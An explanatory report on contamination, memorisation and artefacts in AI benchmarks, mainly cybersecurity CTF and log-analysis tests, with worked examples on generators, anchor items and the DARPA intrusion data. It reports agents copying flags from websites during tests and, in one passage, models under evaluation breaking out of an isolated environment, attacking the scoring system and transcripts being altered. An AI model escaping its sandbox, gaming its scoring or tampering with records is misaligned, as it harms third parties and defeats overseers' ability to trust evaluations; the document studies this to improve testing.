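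The evidence that solutions are easy to find online is much stronger. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin by searching, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contain 63 cases in which it copied a flag from a website or another outside source and eight in which it followed a published solution. D-CIPHER looked these answers up during the test rather than remembering them from training, but the same web pages could easily end up in training data.

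A more direct test is to ask a model for the flag without giving it the puzzle. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families this way on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver has to work out what a compiled program does. The models saw only a description of each challenge. A flag is usually too long and arbitrary to guess, so a model that reproduces one exactly has almost certainly seen it before.

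Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly. For the challenges from NYU CTF Bench, no model reproduced a complete flag, and the highest rate of partial matches was 3.3%. Models do memorise some flags, then, but this seems rare in the collection that Lee and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues tested older models and included challenges outside reverse engineering, so their result doesn't contradict this one. A model could also remember how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag, which this test wouldn't detect.

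Benkraouda and colleagues renamed or paraphrased challenges and found that agents could still solve most of those they had solved before. They take this as a sign of genuine analysis, but an agent that already knew the flag might also pass this test, because renaming or paraphrasing a challenge doesn't change its flag.

### Could the live challenges just be harder?

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 14.4% and 6.3%. Even if all six combinations always solved the same challenges, which is the worst case for precision, the margin of error on the 8.2-point difference would be about 6.3 points. The real margin could be larger, because there were only five live competitions and challenges from the same competition may resemble each other.

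Difficulty is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions by their weights on CTFtime, a website that tracks such events and bases the weights on participation, results and community votes. The weights average 39.6 for the live events and 31.6 for the old ones, which suggests that the live events were somewhat harder. However, the medians are almost identical, at 24.7 and 24.8, and the averages differ because two live events have very high weights.

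One of these, SekaiCTF, was clearly too hard for the agents. Five of the six combinations solved none of its 37 challenges. But SekaiCTF doesn't account for the gap, because leaving it out raises the live average to at most 7.9%, which is still not much more than half the average for the old challenges.

However, the weights are a poor measure of difficulty for an AI agent because they describe whole events, and a popular competition can include both easy and very hard challenges. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate difficulty from contamination and call their results suggestive. A reasonable reading is that results on old challenges overstate how well these agents would do on new ones, partly because of differences in difficulty and partly because of contamination.

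### The same attack in different code

When a model scores differently on different challenges, it is hard to rule out that some are simply more difficult. *Capture the Flags* avoids this problem with a tool, Evolve-CTF, that changes a challenge's code but not the attack needed to solve it. The study used 24 versions of each of 16 Python challenges, including the original. It tested nine models, four of them also at a high-reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs.

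| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions that have no effect | 95.1% |
| Added functions that do nothing useful | 94.3% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition together | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation alone | 28.4% |

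The heavy obfuscation came from a separate tool that renames everything, encrypts the text in the program and compresses the result. Some agents recognised the compression and wrote a script to undo it. In one failed run, the agent used so much of its budget before correcting a mistake in its script that it couldn't finish the challenge.

None of the changes replaces the flag, so these results are evidence about whether agents had memorised it. Obfuscating the code reduced success to 28.4%, whereas it would have made little difference if agents had mostly been reciting flags from memory. Much of the remaining success came from three challenges that an agent could solve just by running the supplied program. If agents always solved those three, their success rate on the other 13 was about 12%. Most of their success on the original versions must therefore have depended on reading the code.

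The results are much weaker evidence about whether agents had memorised the attacks, which work on every version. Obfuscation might stop an agent from recognising a familiar puzzle, but it also makes the code harder to read for an agent that has never seen the puzzle before. In 97.9% of failures, the agent reached the limit of 200,000 tokens, and in only 1.1% it submitted three wrong flags. The combined additions also nearly doubled the number of tool calls, from 4,440 to 8,776. One would expect this from harder instances, whether or not the agents could still use memorised attacks.

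The choice of challenges also limits the conclusions. The researchers wanted challenges that models could already solve, since making an unsolvable challenge harder would reveal nothing. In a preliminary test, models reliably solved 19 of the 20 Python challenges from the Intercode collection, but only two of 18 from the Cybench collection. Of the final 16 challenges, 14 came from Intercode. If models solved some of these from memory, the selection would have favoured memorised challenges. Either way, the 98.0% success rate on the originals doesn't represent Python challenges in general.

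### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Researchers have argued about the same problem for longer in mathematics benchmarks. In 2024, researchers, most of them at Apple, published *GSM-Symbolic*, which made templates from 100 of GSM8K's school maths questions and drew 50 new instances from each. They tested 25 models and reported that performance fell on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88.0% on the original questions and 82.1% on the new ones. They suggested contamination as one explanation and also argued that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

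GPT-4o's score slipped only from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini's rose from 93.0% to 94.5%, although the paper describes the drop as universal.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that most of the drops could be due to chance. There are 5,000 new questions but only 100 originals, so the original scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88.0% runs from 80% to 93%, which includes its score on the new questions. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, 21 showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better.

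Two of these four results are doubtful. Gemma-7b, one of the three models that did worse, and Llama3-8b, the one that did better, each have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions in the GSM-Symbolic table as their instruction-tuned versions, even though the scores on the original questions differ. This looks like a copying error.

Non-significant results for individual models don't prove that there was no drop. When Ivanova and colleagues tested seven models together, they found weak evidence of a drop (p-values of 0.047 and 0.078, depending on which models they included). They didn't have results for each question, so their tests for individual models treated the original and new questions as unrelated samples. Comparing each original with its own variants can detect smaller differences.

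Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and made this comparison. They used a statistical model with a separate baseline difficulty for each template to estimate whether new instances lower the chance of a correct answer. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. Gemma-7b, whose score in the original table looks like a copying error, was not among them.

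The new instances were also harder. In the template that GSM-Symbolic uses as its example, the original question has 62 toys, but the generator picks a total between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often Phi-3.5-mini would get the three sums in this question right. Their estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

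Długosz and colleagues then confirmed across the whole benchmark that the new questions contain larger numbers. When they allowed for this, the effect of new instances was no longer significant in four of the eight models, though there may still be an effect in those four.

Larger numbers didn't explain the drop for two of the eight models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. Długosz and colleagues suspect that these two relied on patterns from their training data. But the drop was no longer statistically significant in either model when they changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, and they acknowledge that sensitivity to formatting could be responsible instead.

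GSM-Symbolic also tests the effect of changing only names or only numbers. Scores stayed close to the originals when only names changed and fell more when numbers changed. Memorised answers could explain this, because new numbers usually change the answer and new names don't. Harder arithmetic could explain it equally well, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two because new numbers can change both the answer and the difficulty of the arithmetic.

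A later version of GSM-Symbolic concedes that its results wouldn't be significant under its critics' assumptions, but rejects those assumptions. It argues that a solver who truly understands a school maths question should get it right every time, whatever names it uses. This is a reasonable standard for reliability, but a model can fail to meet it because of occasional slips, so failure isn't evidence of memorisation.

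The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a supposedly irrelevant remark to each question, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks were never published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. Across all 945 questions, the drop was about as large as before.

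GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. Many of the others, such as a second price for the same item, could reasonably change the answer. On the 117 questions whose remarks were irrelevant, the models lost between zero and two points, which was not distinguishable from no loss. A set this small could miss a drop of a few points but not one close to the original 32-point drop, so most of the apparent failure of reasoning came from ambiguous questions.

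### Separating memory, difficulty and chance

A score can drop on new instances because the model has lost the help of memorised answers, because the instances are harder, or because of sampling noise. One way to separate these causes is to test a second model that can't have memorised the old instances, such as one trained before they were published. Any drop in its score must come from difficulty or noise. Here is an invented example:

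| Model | Old instances | New instances | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained after the old instances leaked | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Trained before they leaked | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

The estimated effect of memory is 12 − 8 = 4 points. To see whether 4 points could be noise, the tester calculates the same difference for each template and measures how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is 30 points, 150 templates give a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the tester can't conclude that memory had any effect. With 600 templates, the margin would be 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish a 4-point effect from noise.

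This method assumes that the harder instances affect both models equally, which may be wrong. Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers hurt some models and not others. A benchmark's maintainers can avoid the assumption if they plan ahead:

1. Generate two instances of every template from the same parameter ranges.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which instance to publish and which to keep secret.
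3. When a new model comes out, test it several times on both.
4. Average the difference between published and secret instances over all templates, and calculate the margin of error from how much the difference varies between templates.

The coin toss makes the two sets equally hard on average, so a score difference larger than the margin of error is good evidence of memorised answers. For the failed-login template, the maintainers could make the comparison more precise by giving both logs the same length and the same gap between the two busiest addresses. The comparison only detects memory of particular instances, because a model that learned how to solve the template from the published ones would score higher on both sets.

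A company that trains its own models can also estimate how contamination affects their scores. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of language models with the same training, except that one model in each pair also received a random number of copies of each test question, from zero to 256. The score of the model without these extra questions shows what the other model would probably have scored without contamination.

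Wei and colleagues found that standard methods for detecting memorised text were nearly perfect for questions that appeared 64 times or more in the training data, but little better than guessing for questions that appeared once. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a question was absent from a model's training data.

They also show why removing leaked questions from a benchmark may not give a fair score. If leaks are random, the remaining questions are still representative. If harder questions leak more often, removing them leaves an easier test, and the corrected score is still too high. With hacking challenges, the easy ones may leak more often, because more players solve them and can publish solutions. Removing every challenge with a public solution would then leave mostly hard ones and make a model look worse than it is.

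## Which kinds of contamination survive new versions?

Drawing new parameters makes a memorised answer useless, but a model can also learn how to solve a template, know the public facts behind a question, or find the answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the remedies each type defeats, which makes it easier to check what a new version of a benchmark fixes:

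| What the model gets | Type | Do new parameters help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | Direct | Yes, if the answer changes | Keeping the questions secret |
| A close variant of the question | Direct | Yes against a remembered answer, no against a learned method | Keeping the questions secret |
| The template, or the method for solving it | Distributional | No | Templates the model hasn't seen |
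| The facts behind the question | Derivative | Rarely, because the other facts are public too | Invented facts, or questions that combine several sources |
| News of how an event turned out | Temporal | Only if the new event is recent enough | Questions about undecided events |
| The answer, during the test | Acquired | Yes against old answers posted online | Isolating the test and reviewing the agent's actions |

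Exact copies and close variants count as one type because secrecy would have prevented both. The table departs from Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy in one place. They list regenerating questions from a published generator as a remedy for distributional contamination, but training experiments suggest that it doesn't work.

### Leaked questions and close variants

New parameters also defeat an answer that a model remembers from a paraphrase of the question. But many benchmarks can't compute a new answer, so their maintainers reword the questions instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested how well this works. They took ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, trained copies of them on five benchmarks, and compared 20 ways of updating the questions. They used two measures:

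- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update.
- *Resistance* is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result whether or not it has trained on the originals.

Total scores can hide a change in what a benchmark tests. If a model solves questions 1 and 2 of a five-question benchmark but questions 4 and 5 of the updated version, it scores 40% both times. Only question 3 has the same result in both versions, so fidelity is just 20%.

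Sixteen of the updates kept the meaning of each question, for example by swapping in synonyms or translating the text. None was significantly more resistant than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. The other four used a language model to write new questions with different meanings. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, these four raised resistance from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.97 under mild contamination, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.70. On a science benchmark, one of them turned a simple question about the products of a chemical reaction into a comparison of several reactions.

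Sun and colleagues conclude that no update does well on both measures, although in their own results, translating a set of questions about fictional subjects into Chinese scored about 0.96 on each. Uncontaminated models presumably knew hardly any of the answers in either language, which makes high fidelity easy to achieve.

The study doesn't test templates directly, because none of the 20 updates draws new values and computes a new answer. Fidelity would also be a harsh measure for templates, because a model with an 80% chance of solving any instance would get the same result on two equally hard instances only 68% of the time.

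Detecting close variants in training data is difficult too. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewritten test questions and found that scores on the originals rose. Some of the rewrites put new numbers into the same problem, much as a template generator does. Their detector has the model answer a question 50 times and measures the probabilities of the least likely words in each answer. If these probabilities vary a lot between answers, the model may be switching between reciting an answer and working one out.

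The usual measure of such a detector is the chance that it ranks a contaminated question above a clean one, and guessing gives 50%. DVD reached 67% to 77% in 16 tests on Qwen models and beat the older methods in 15 of them. These scores are progress, but they are too low to settle whether a particular question leaked. The detector also needs word probabilities, which companies often don't provide for hosted models.

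Another method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, this can't detect paraphrases or questions that leaked one at a time.

Filtering variants out of the training data is no easier. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had confirmed for two programming benchmarks.

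### Leaked templates and methods

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on some of a benchmark's questions helps with the rest. They split MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles in story form, into halves and trained Olmo 3 on one half or on rewritten versions of it. Its score rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether trained on exact copies or rewrites. Training on text that was merely similar had almost no effect.

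On a separate set of detective stories, the score stayed near 28%, and random guessing would have scored about 24%. The result is therefore weak evidence that Olmo 3 had learned to solve MuSR puzzles rather than to reason better in general.

Other benchmarks gave different results. Rewritten logic puzzles barely helped as training data, and some made the model worse. Training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised the score by 17 points on that half but by only 2 on the other. Training on rewritten MBPP problems added 7 points on the other half and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. These gains look more like a real improvement in programming.

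In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed four rewrites of each question from one half of MuSR into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did without the rewrites. The researchers based the number of rewrites per question on how often equivalents of a single MBPP problem occur in real training data. But all the rewrites together made up 5% of the examples, which is a large share for one benchmark.

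A new instance of a leaked template is much like the unseen half of MuSR, in that the model hasn't seen it but may have practised on others like it. Regeneration is therefore a poor remedy for distributional contamination. Angulo and colleagues also suggest choosing, before the test, a set of changes to the questions that still test the same skill, and reporting scores with and without them. For the failed-login template, these could include asking the same question about Windows login events or a cloud service's sign-in records.

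### Training on a generator

A public generator can give a developer unlimited questions with correct answers, which are ideal for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. The developer may train on these questions without intending to cheat, since they also help teach the skill.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduces a generator called Random-Crypto, which covers 50 types of challenge, from letter-shift ciphers to flawed encryption keys. The program chooses random settings and encrypts a random flag, and a language model writes a short story around the result. The researchers generated 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

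The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and let it run Python code. In each of about 250 steps, it attempted four easy challenges eight times each. A correct flag earned 1 point, code that ran without errors 0.5, a valid request to run code 0.2, and a correctly formatted answer 0.1. An attempt could therefore earn up to 0.8 points without finding the flag.

Muzsai and colleagues compared training with hints, training without hints, and a mixed version that dropped the hints halfway through. The table gives scores after training, with the reported change in percentage points in brackets:

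| Test and measure | With hints | Without hints | Hints, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Crypto, at least one of eight attempts correct | 90% (+80) | 88% (+78) | 90% (+80) |
| Random-Crypto, at least five of eight correct | 14% (+12) | 24% (+22) | 14% (+12) |
| picoCTF, at least one of eight correct | 18% (+11) | 8% (+1) | 18% (+11) |
| AICrypto multiple choice, at least one of eight correct | 4% (0) | 3% (−1) | 19% (+15) |

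The gains on Random-Crypto are probably overstated. They are measured from a starting score of 10%, which matches the untrained model's result on the test set of mixed difficulty, but Muzsai and colleagues describe the scores after training as results on easy challenges. Elsewhere they report an improvement from 35% to 88%. If 35% is the starting score on easy challenges, the gain without hints was 53 points, not 78.

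Part of this gain came from following instructions better. Before training, the model often wrote valid code but made up a flag instead of waiting for the code to run. Learning to wait is useful for a security agent, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge of cryptography. Correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps, while the share of correct flags rose from 10% to 30% over all of training.

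The evidence of transfer is modest. On picoCTF, the better versions solved about 13 more of the 120 challenges. Most of the other challenges come with files that the agent couldn't handle well, which left little room for improvement. Training without hints gave the most consistent results on Random-Crypto but almost no gain on picoCTF.

AICrypto's 135 multiple-choice questions have four to eight options each. If only one option is right, random guessing would answer 66% to 90% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. The best trained model reached 19%. Most responses were probably unusable, so the 15-point gain may come more from the form of the answers than from knowledge of cryptography.

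Some benchmarks now come with their own training questions. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a plain-English request into an exact command for a security tool. It was published with 5,000 test questions and 3,504 training questions from the same source. Training a small model on the training questions raised its average score from 71.7% to 79.2%, close to the 80.2% of a model more than 80 times its size. The gains came when the model worked without the tools' documentation. With the documentation, its score went from 89.5% to 89.3%.

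The KaliBench training questions cover only 962 of the 1,642 tools in the test. The model's improvement on the other 680 would show how much of what it learned was about writing commands in general rather than about particular tools.

### Real skill or fitting to the test?

Whether training on a template's questions makes a benchmark score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to show. A company that only needs a model to count failed logins can sensibly train it on a million instances of a template that asks for that count. The same training makes the score misleading if the company treats it as evidence that the model can investigate break-ins.

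If a model improves on new instances of a template it has practised, it didn't just memorise answers. Improvement on unfamiliar templates for the same skill is stronger evidence that it has learned the skill, and improvement on a separately designed test is stronger still. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting such a test as a control alongside the main benchmark, and choosing one on which the model already scores well above chance.

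One objection is that if developers can train models on every common task, it may not matter much whether the skills extend to new ones. Training on every common task is a reasonable goal for routine work such as counting logins, but it is riskier for detecting attacks, because attackers have a reason to try something the defender hasn't seen.

### Questions about public facts

A template can produce a new question about a fact that appeared many times in the model's training data. In MITRE-QA's catalogue questions, replacing one vulnerability with another changes the answer, but the new answer is in the same catalogue. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help either. Angulo and colleagues consider the problem endemic in cybersecurity, law and clinical genomics, where experts have to document the facts publicly before anyone can write questions about them.

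An analyst benefits from a model that can identify CVE-2023-34362, and a benchmark can test that recall openly. Recall becomes a problem when a benchmark presents it as reasoning. Questions that combine several entries are harder to answer from memory, although catalogues and security websites often show linked entries together.

New vulnerabilities give some protection, but only until the next model's training data includes them. Questions about the future have a similar problem. Suppose a benchmark question written in March is whether attackers will exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and they do so in June. A model trained on data up to September may have the outcome in its training data, even if nobody has published the question.

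### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find answers that were never in its training data, as Lee and colleagues saw with old hacking challenges. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six medical benchmarks, whose questions are copied on many websites. They distinguish three levels of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that also contain the answer.

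On MedMCQA, one of the earlier exam-based sets that Wang and colleagues tested, an agent found both question and answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found an answer, its accuracy was usually above 95%. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but their comparisons assume that leaked questions are as hard as the others, which may not be true.

A new log with a new answer largely prevents an agent from looking up the answer online, because no website has it yet. However, the agent might download a public generator and recreate the test if it can work out the random choices. It might also find the answer in the test environment itself, such as in a file that the designers forgot to remove. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat acquired contamination as a property of each test run, which benchmark makers can't rule out in advance.

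Cutting off the internet, the obvious precaution, can fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the test. It first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found they had targeted the scoring system. Someone should therefore monitor the environment's boundary from outside, particularly since the investigators found that the transcripts of the run had been altered.

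Isolation also makes a test less realistic, because analysts routinely look up addresses and vulnerabilities online. A local copy of selected reference pages is a good compromise, though someone has to choose the pages and keep them up to date.

### What secrecy and replacement cost

The easiest way to keep a test secret is to hide its *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. The same seed always produces the same questions. If the generator is public and the seed is secret, outsiders can inspect the code, and the maintainers can release the seed after the test so that others can reproduce it. The seed has to come from a very large range, because if there were only 10,000 possible seeds, anyone could generate every test in advance. A secret seed protects the answers, but developers can still train on the generator.

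Keeping templates secret prevents this kind of contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Critics could identify the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they knew the rules that produced them. A few auditors could inspect secret templates in confidence, but readers would then have to trust the auditors. Templates also become harder to keep secret with each test, because testing a hosted model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

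Maintainers can publish some template families and hold back others. If they choose at random which to publish, a model that does much better on the published families has probably benefited from training on them. The comparison needs many templates. With 75 published and 75 secret ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points if results vary between templates as much as ChatGPT-4o's did in DIA-Bench. Comparing the model with an older one that couldn't have trained on the published templates would help account for some templates being harder than others.

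New source data, such as logs from newly staged attacks, can test methods that no earlier version covered, but it is expensive to produce. Sun and colleagues cite a cost of more than $120,000 for GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, or about $270 per question. New data can also change the benchmark's difficulty, so a higher score on a later version might mean a better model or an easier benchmark.

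### Linking versions with anchor items

Changes to a benchmark can shift scores substantially. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the same models' scores before and after revisions to a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The median ratio between the two scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, depending on the revision.

The usual solution in educational testing is to keep some questions, called *anchor items*, in both versions. Suppose the 2026 and 2027 versions of a log benchmark share 30 items. Each year, the maintainers estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties on a scale where zero is the average ability of that year's models. The anchors' average difficulty is 0 in 2026 and −0.4 in 2027. The items are unchanged, so they look easier only because the 2027 models are better.

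The maintainers therefore add 0.4 to every ability and difficulty from 2027. A model with an ability of 0.3 on the 2027 scale has an ability of 0.7 on the 2026 scale. Its chance of solving an average anchor is 67% by the formula used for item families. Without the correction, its chance would appear to be 57%.

Anchors must stay secret while they are in use. If these 30 leaked and their average difficulty in 2027 came out as −0.9, the maintainers would add 0.9 instead of 0.4. Every 2027 model would then look better than it is, including models that had never seen the anchors. Maintainers can drop an anchor that has become much easier than the rest, but this won't work if most of them leak together. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to anchors with more responses and tolerates changes in single anchors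 if the set as a whole is stable.

AI models can serve as anchors too. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions by having the same models answer all of them, which is rarely practical with students. A stored copy of an old model is especially useful because it can't have trained on questions written later. Hosted models are less reliable for this, since a company can update a model without changing its name.

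The choice of models matters when comparing two versions of a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines seven AI systems that took both the old and new versions of a test of how long a task AI can complete, made by the evaluation organisation METR. A doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so adding a fixed number of doublings to the old results would be wrong for most systems. The paper recommends choosing shared systems or items from across the range of scores and from several model families. If all the models were weak, they would fail every hard new question, and the maintainers could not tell which of those questions were harder.

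## In what ways are generated questions and logs too regular?

New parameters change the values in a question but not the rest of the template. A model can exploit whatever stays the same, even if it hasn't seen any leaked answers. Some of these regularities are in the question and others are in the data.

### Regular questions

The failed-login question narrows the search before the model opens the log. It names the host and the hour, so the model doesn't have to detect that anything is wrong. It requires a source address, which rules out every user name and process, and it guarantees that exactly one address has the most failed logins. Because the wording never changes, a model can recognise the template from its first few words and run the same procedure each time. Rewording the question makes the template slightly harder to recognise but still reveals the host, the hour and the type of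 answer.

Multiple-choice versions can also be answered without counting. Suppose the three wrong options are drawn at random from the other 253 addresses. The log contains only six outside addresses, the top one and five others, so in 94% of instances none of the wrong options appears in it. A model that searched the log for each option, and guessed among the matches if it found more than one, would score about 97%.

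Drawing the wrong options from the rival addresses fixes this, but a rival with two failures is still an implausible answer if the top address has 150. The best wrong options are answers a solver would reach by making a particular mistake, such as the address that has the most failures if the solver also counts those after the hour ends.

### Regular data, and a repair

The log that the original failed-login generator writes has a worse problem. Within the hour, every other outside address has fewer failures than the top address and no successes. If the office addresses log in only a few times each, the top address always has the most lines, so a model can find it by counting lines per address without checking which logins failed. The top address is also the only outside address that ever logs in successfully, so any successful login from outside the office means the answer to the second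 half of the question is "yes".

Adding a legitimate address with many successful logins, such as a backup service that connects every minute, can prevent a model from finding the address with the most failures just by counting lines. But if the generator always gives the legitimate address 10 to 50 more successes than the top address has failures, the right answer is always the second busiest address, and a model can use that as a shortcut instead.

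A better repair treats all six outside addresses alike:

```
write `fails` failed logins from top to host, at random times in the hour
write 0 to (fails - 1) failed logins from each rival, in the same way

for each of the 6 outside addresses, including top:
    toss a coin
    if heads: write 1 to (3 × fails) accepted logins to host,
              at random times in the hour

answer key = (top, whether top's coin came up heads)
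```

The rest of the generator stays the same. The table shows how often two crude rules find the right address:

| Rule | Original generator | One busy rival added | All addresses treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the address with the most lines | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| Pick the address with the second most lines | 0% | 100% | 26% |

Both rules still beat a random choice among six addresses, which would be right 17% of the time, because each failure is also a line in the log and the top address has the most failures. Answering "yes" to the second half of the question whenever any outside address gets in is now right only 52% of the time.

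The repaired log is still too regular. The generator draws the number of failures uniformly, so 20 failures are as likely as 200, and it uses only a few addresses. The log has no damaged lines, gaps or entries from other services. These features don't reveal the answer, but they make the log easier to read than a real one. Designers should treat this regularity as a separate problem from shortcuts, because removing every shortcut can still leave an unrealistically easy task.

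### The DARPA intrusion-detection data

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. To avoid exposing private data, the laboratory simulated an Air Force base and launched attacks against it. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. The data became a standard benchmark.

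*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) criticizes mainly the 1998 round, in detail. Its main objection is that the laboratory had published no evidence that its background traffic would trigger false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless but odd data, which specialists call "crud", such as badly fragmented packets and sudden floods from faulty software. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it.

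The simulated base also had very little traffic. It supposedly had hundreds of workstations, but on four days that McHugh checked, its traffic averaged between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, were by far the most common attacks in practice, but only 64 of the 311 attacks in the data were probes. And 85 of the test attacks hit just three machines, so a system could have cut its false alarms by ignoring all the other machines.

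McHugh didn't measure whether any of this had changed the results, and answered "Does it matter?" with "Perhaps and perhaps not". Mahoney and Chan (2003) did measure it, in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checks one byte of each packet sent to open a connection and raises an alarm if the byte's value never occurred in the training data.

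The best version used only the third of the four numbers in the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms. Many of the attacks this version detected were on public web and mail servers, where connections from new addresses should be normal.

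To find out why it worked, Mahoney and Chan compared the simulated traffic with traffic to a university department's server:

| Feature of incoming traffic | Different values, simulated | Different values, real |
|---|---|---|
| Client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live (a counter that routers lower as they pass a packet on) | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window size (how much data the sender is ready to receive) | 7 | 523 |
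| Browser or other program named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| SSH client version | 1 | 32 |

The larger size of the real sample doesn't explain the difference in addresses. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, whereas 53% of the real ones appeared only in the second half of the traffic. 45% of the real addresses made just one connection, and none of the simulated ones did.

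An irrelevant detail, such as the time-to-live counter, can identify an attack. Several unrelated attacks had values of 126 or 253, which never occurred in the training traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines. Similarly, the only simulated mail connections that skipped the usual greeting were two attacks, but 3% of real mail connections also skipped it.

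Mahoney and Chan then mixed the university traffic into the simulation, shifting the timestamps so that both seemed to happen at the same time. The best one-byte detector found no attacks in the mixed traffic. They also retested serious detectors, including four of their own, and judged whether each detection had a plausible reason. For example, an unfamiliar sender is a plausible reason for an alarm on a service that requires a login, but not on a public website.

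| Detector | Attacks detected in simulated traffic | Of these, plausible | Attacks detected in mixed traffic | Of these, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Across the four detectors, implausible detections fell from 156 to 25, which is good evidence that the simulated traffic had contained unintended clues to the attacks. But plausible detections also fell, from 157 to 81. The test allows only 100 false alarms, and detectors reach that limit sooner on real traffic, so part of the drop is due to a harder task rather than the loss of those clues. The real traffic came from a single server, and Mahoney and Chan admit that their rules for plausibility are somewhat subjective.

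They also expect these differences to matter little for systems that search for the signatures of known attacks. An artefact inflates a score only if the tested system can use it, but a language model that reads whole records could use nearly any artefact.

The data remained popular anyway, partly because researchers had few alternatives. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) described it as widely used despite its known artefacts.

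### Detectors trained on synthetic code

In a more recent example, Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, tested models that decide whether a single function of program code contains a vulnerability. One model, LineVul, was trained on part of Juliet, a collection of 253,002 short functions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology created to test code-checking tools. They then tested it on other Juliet functions and on four sets of real code.

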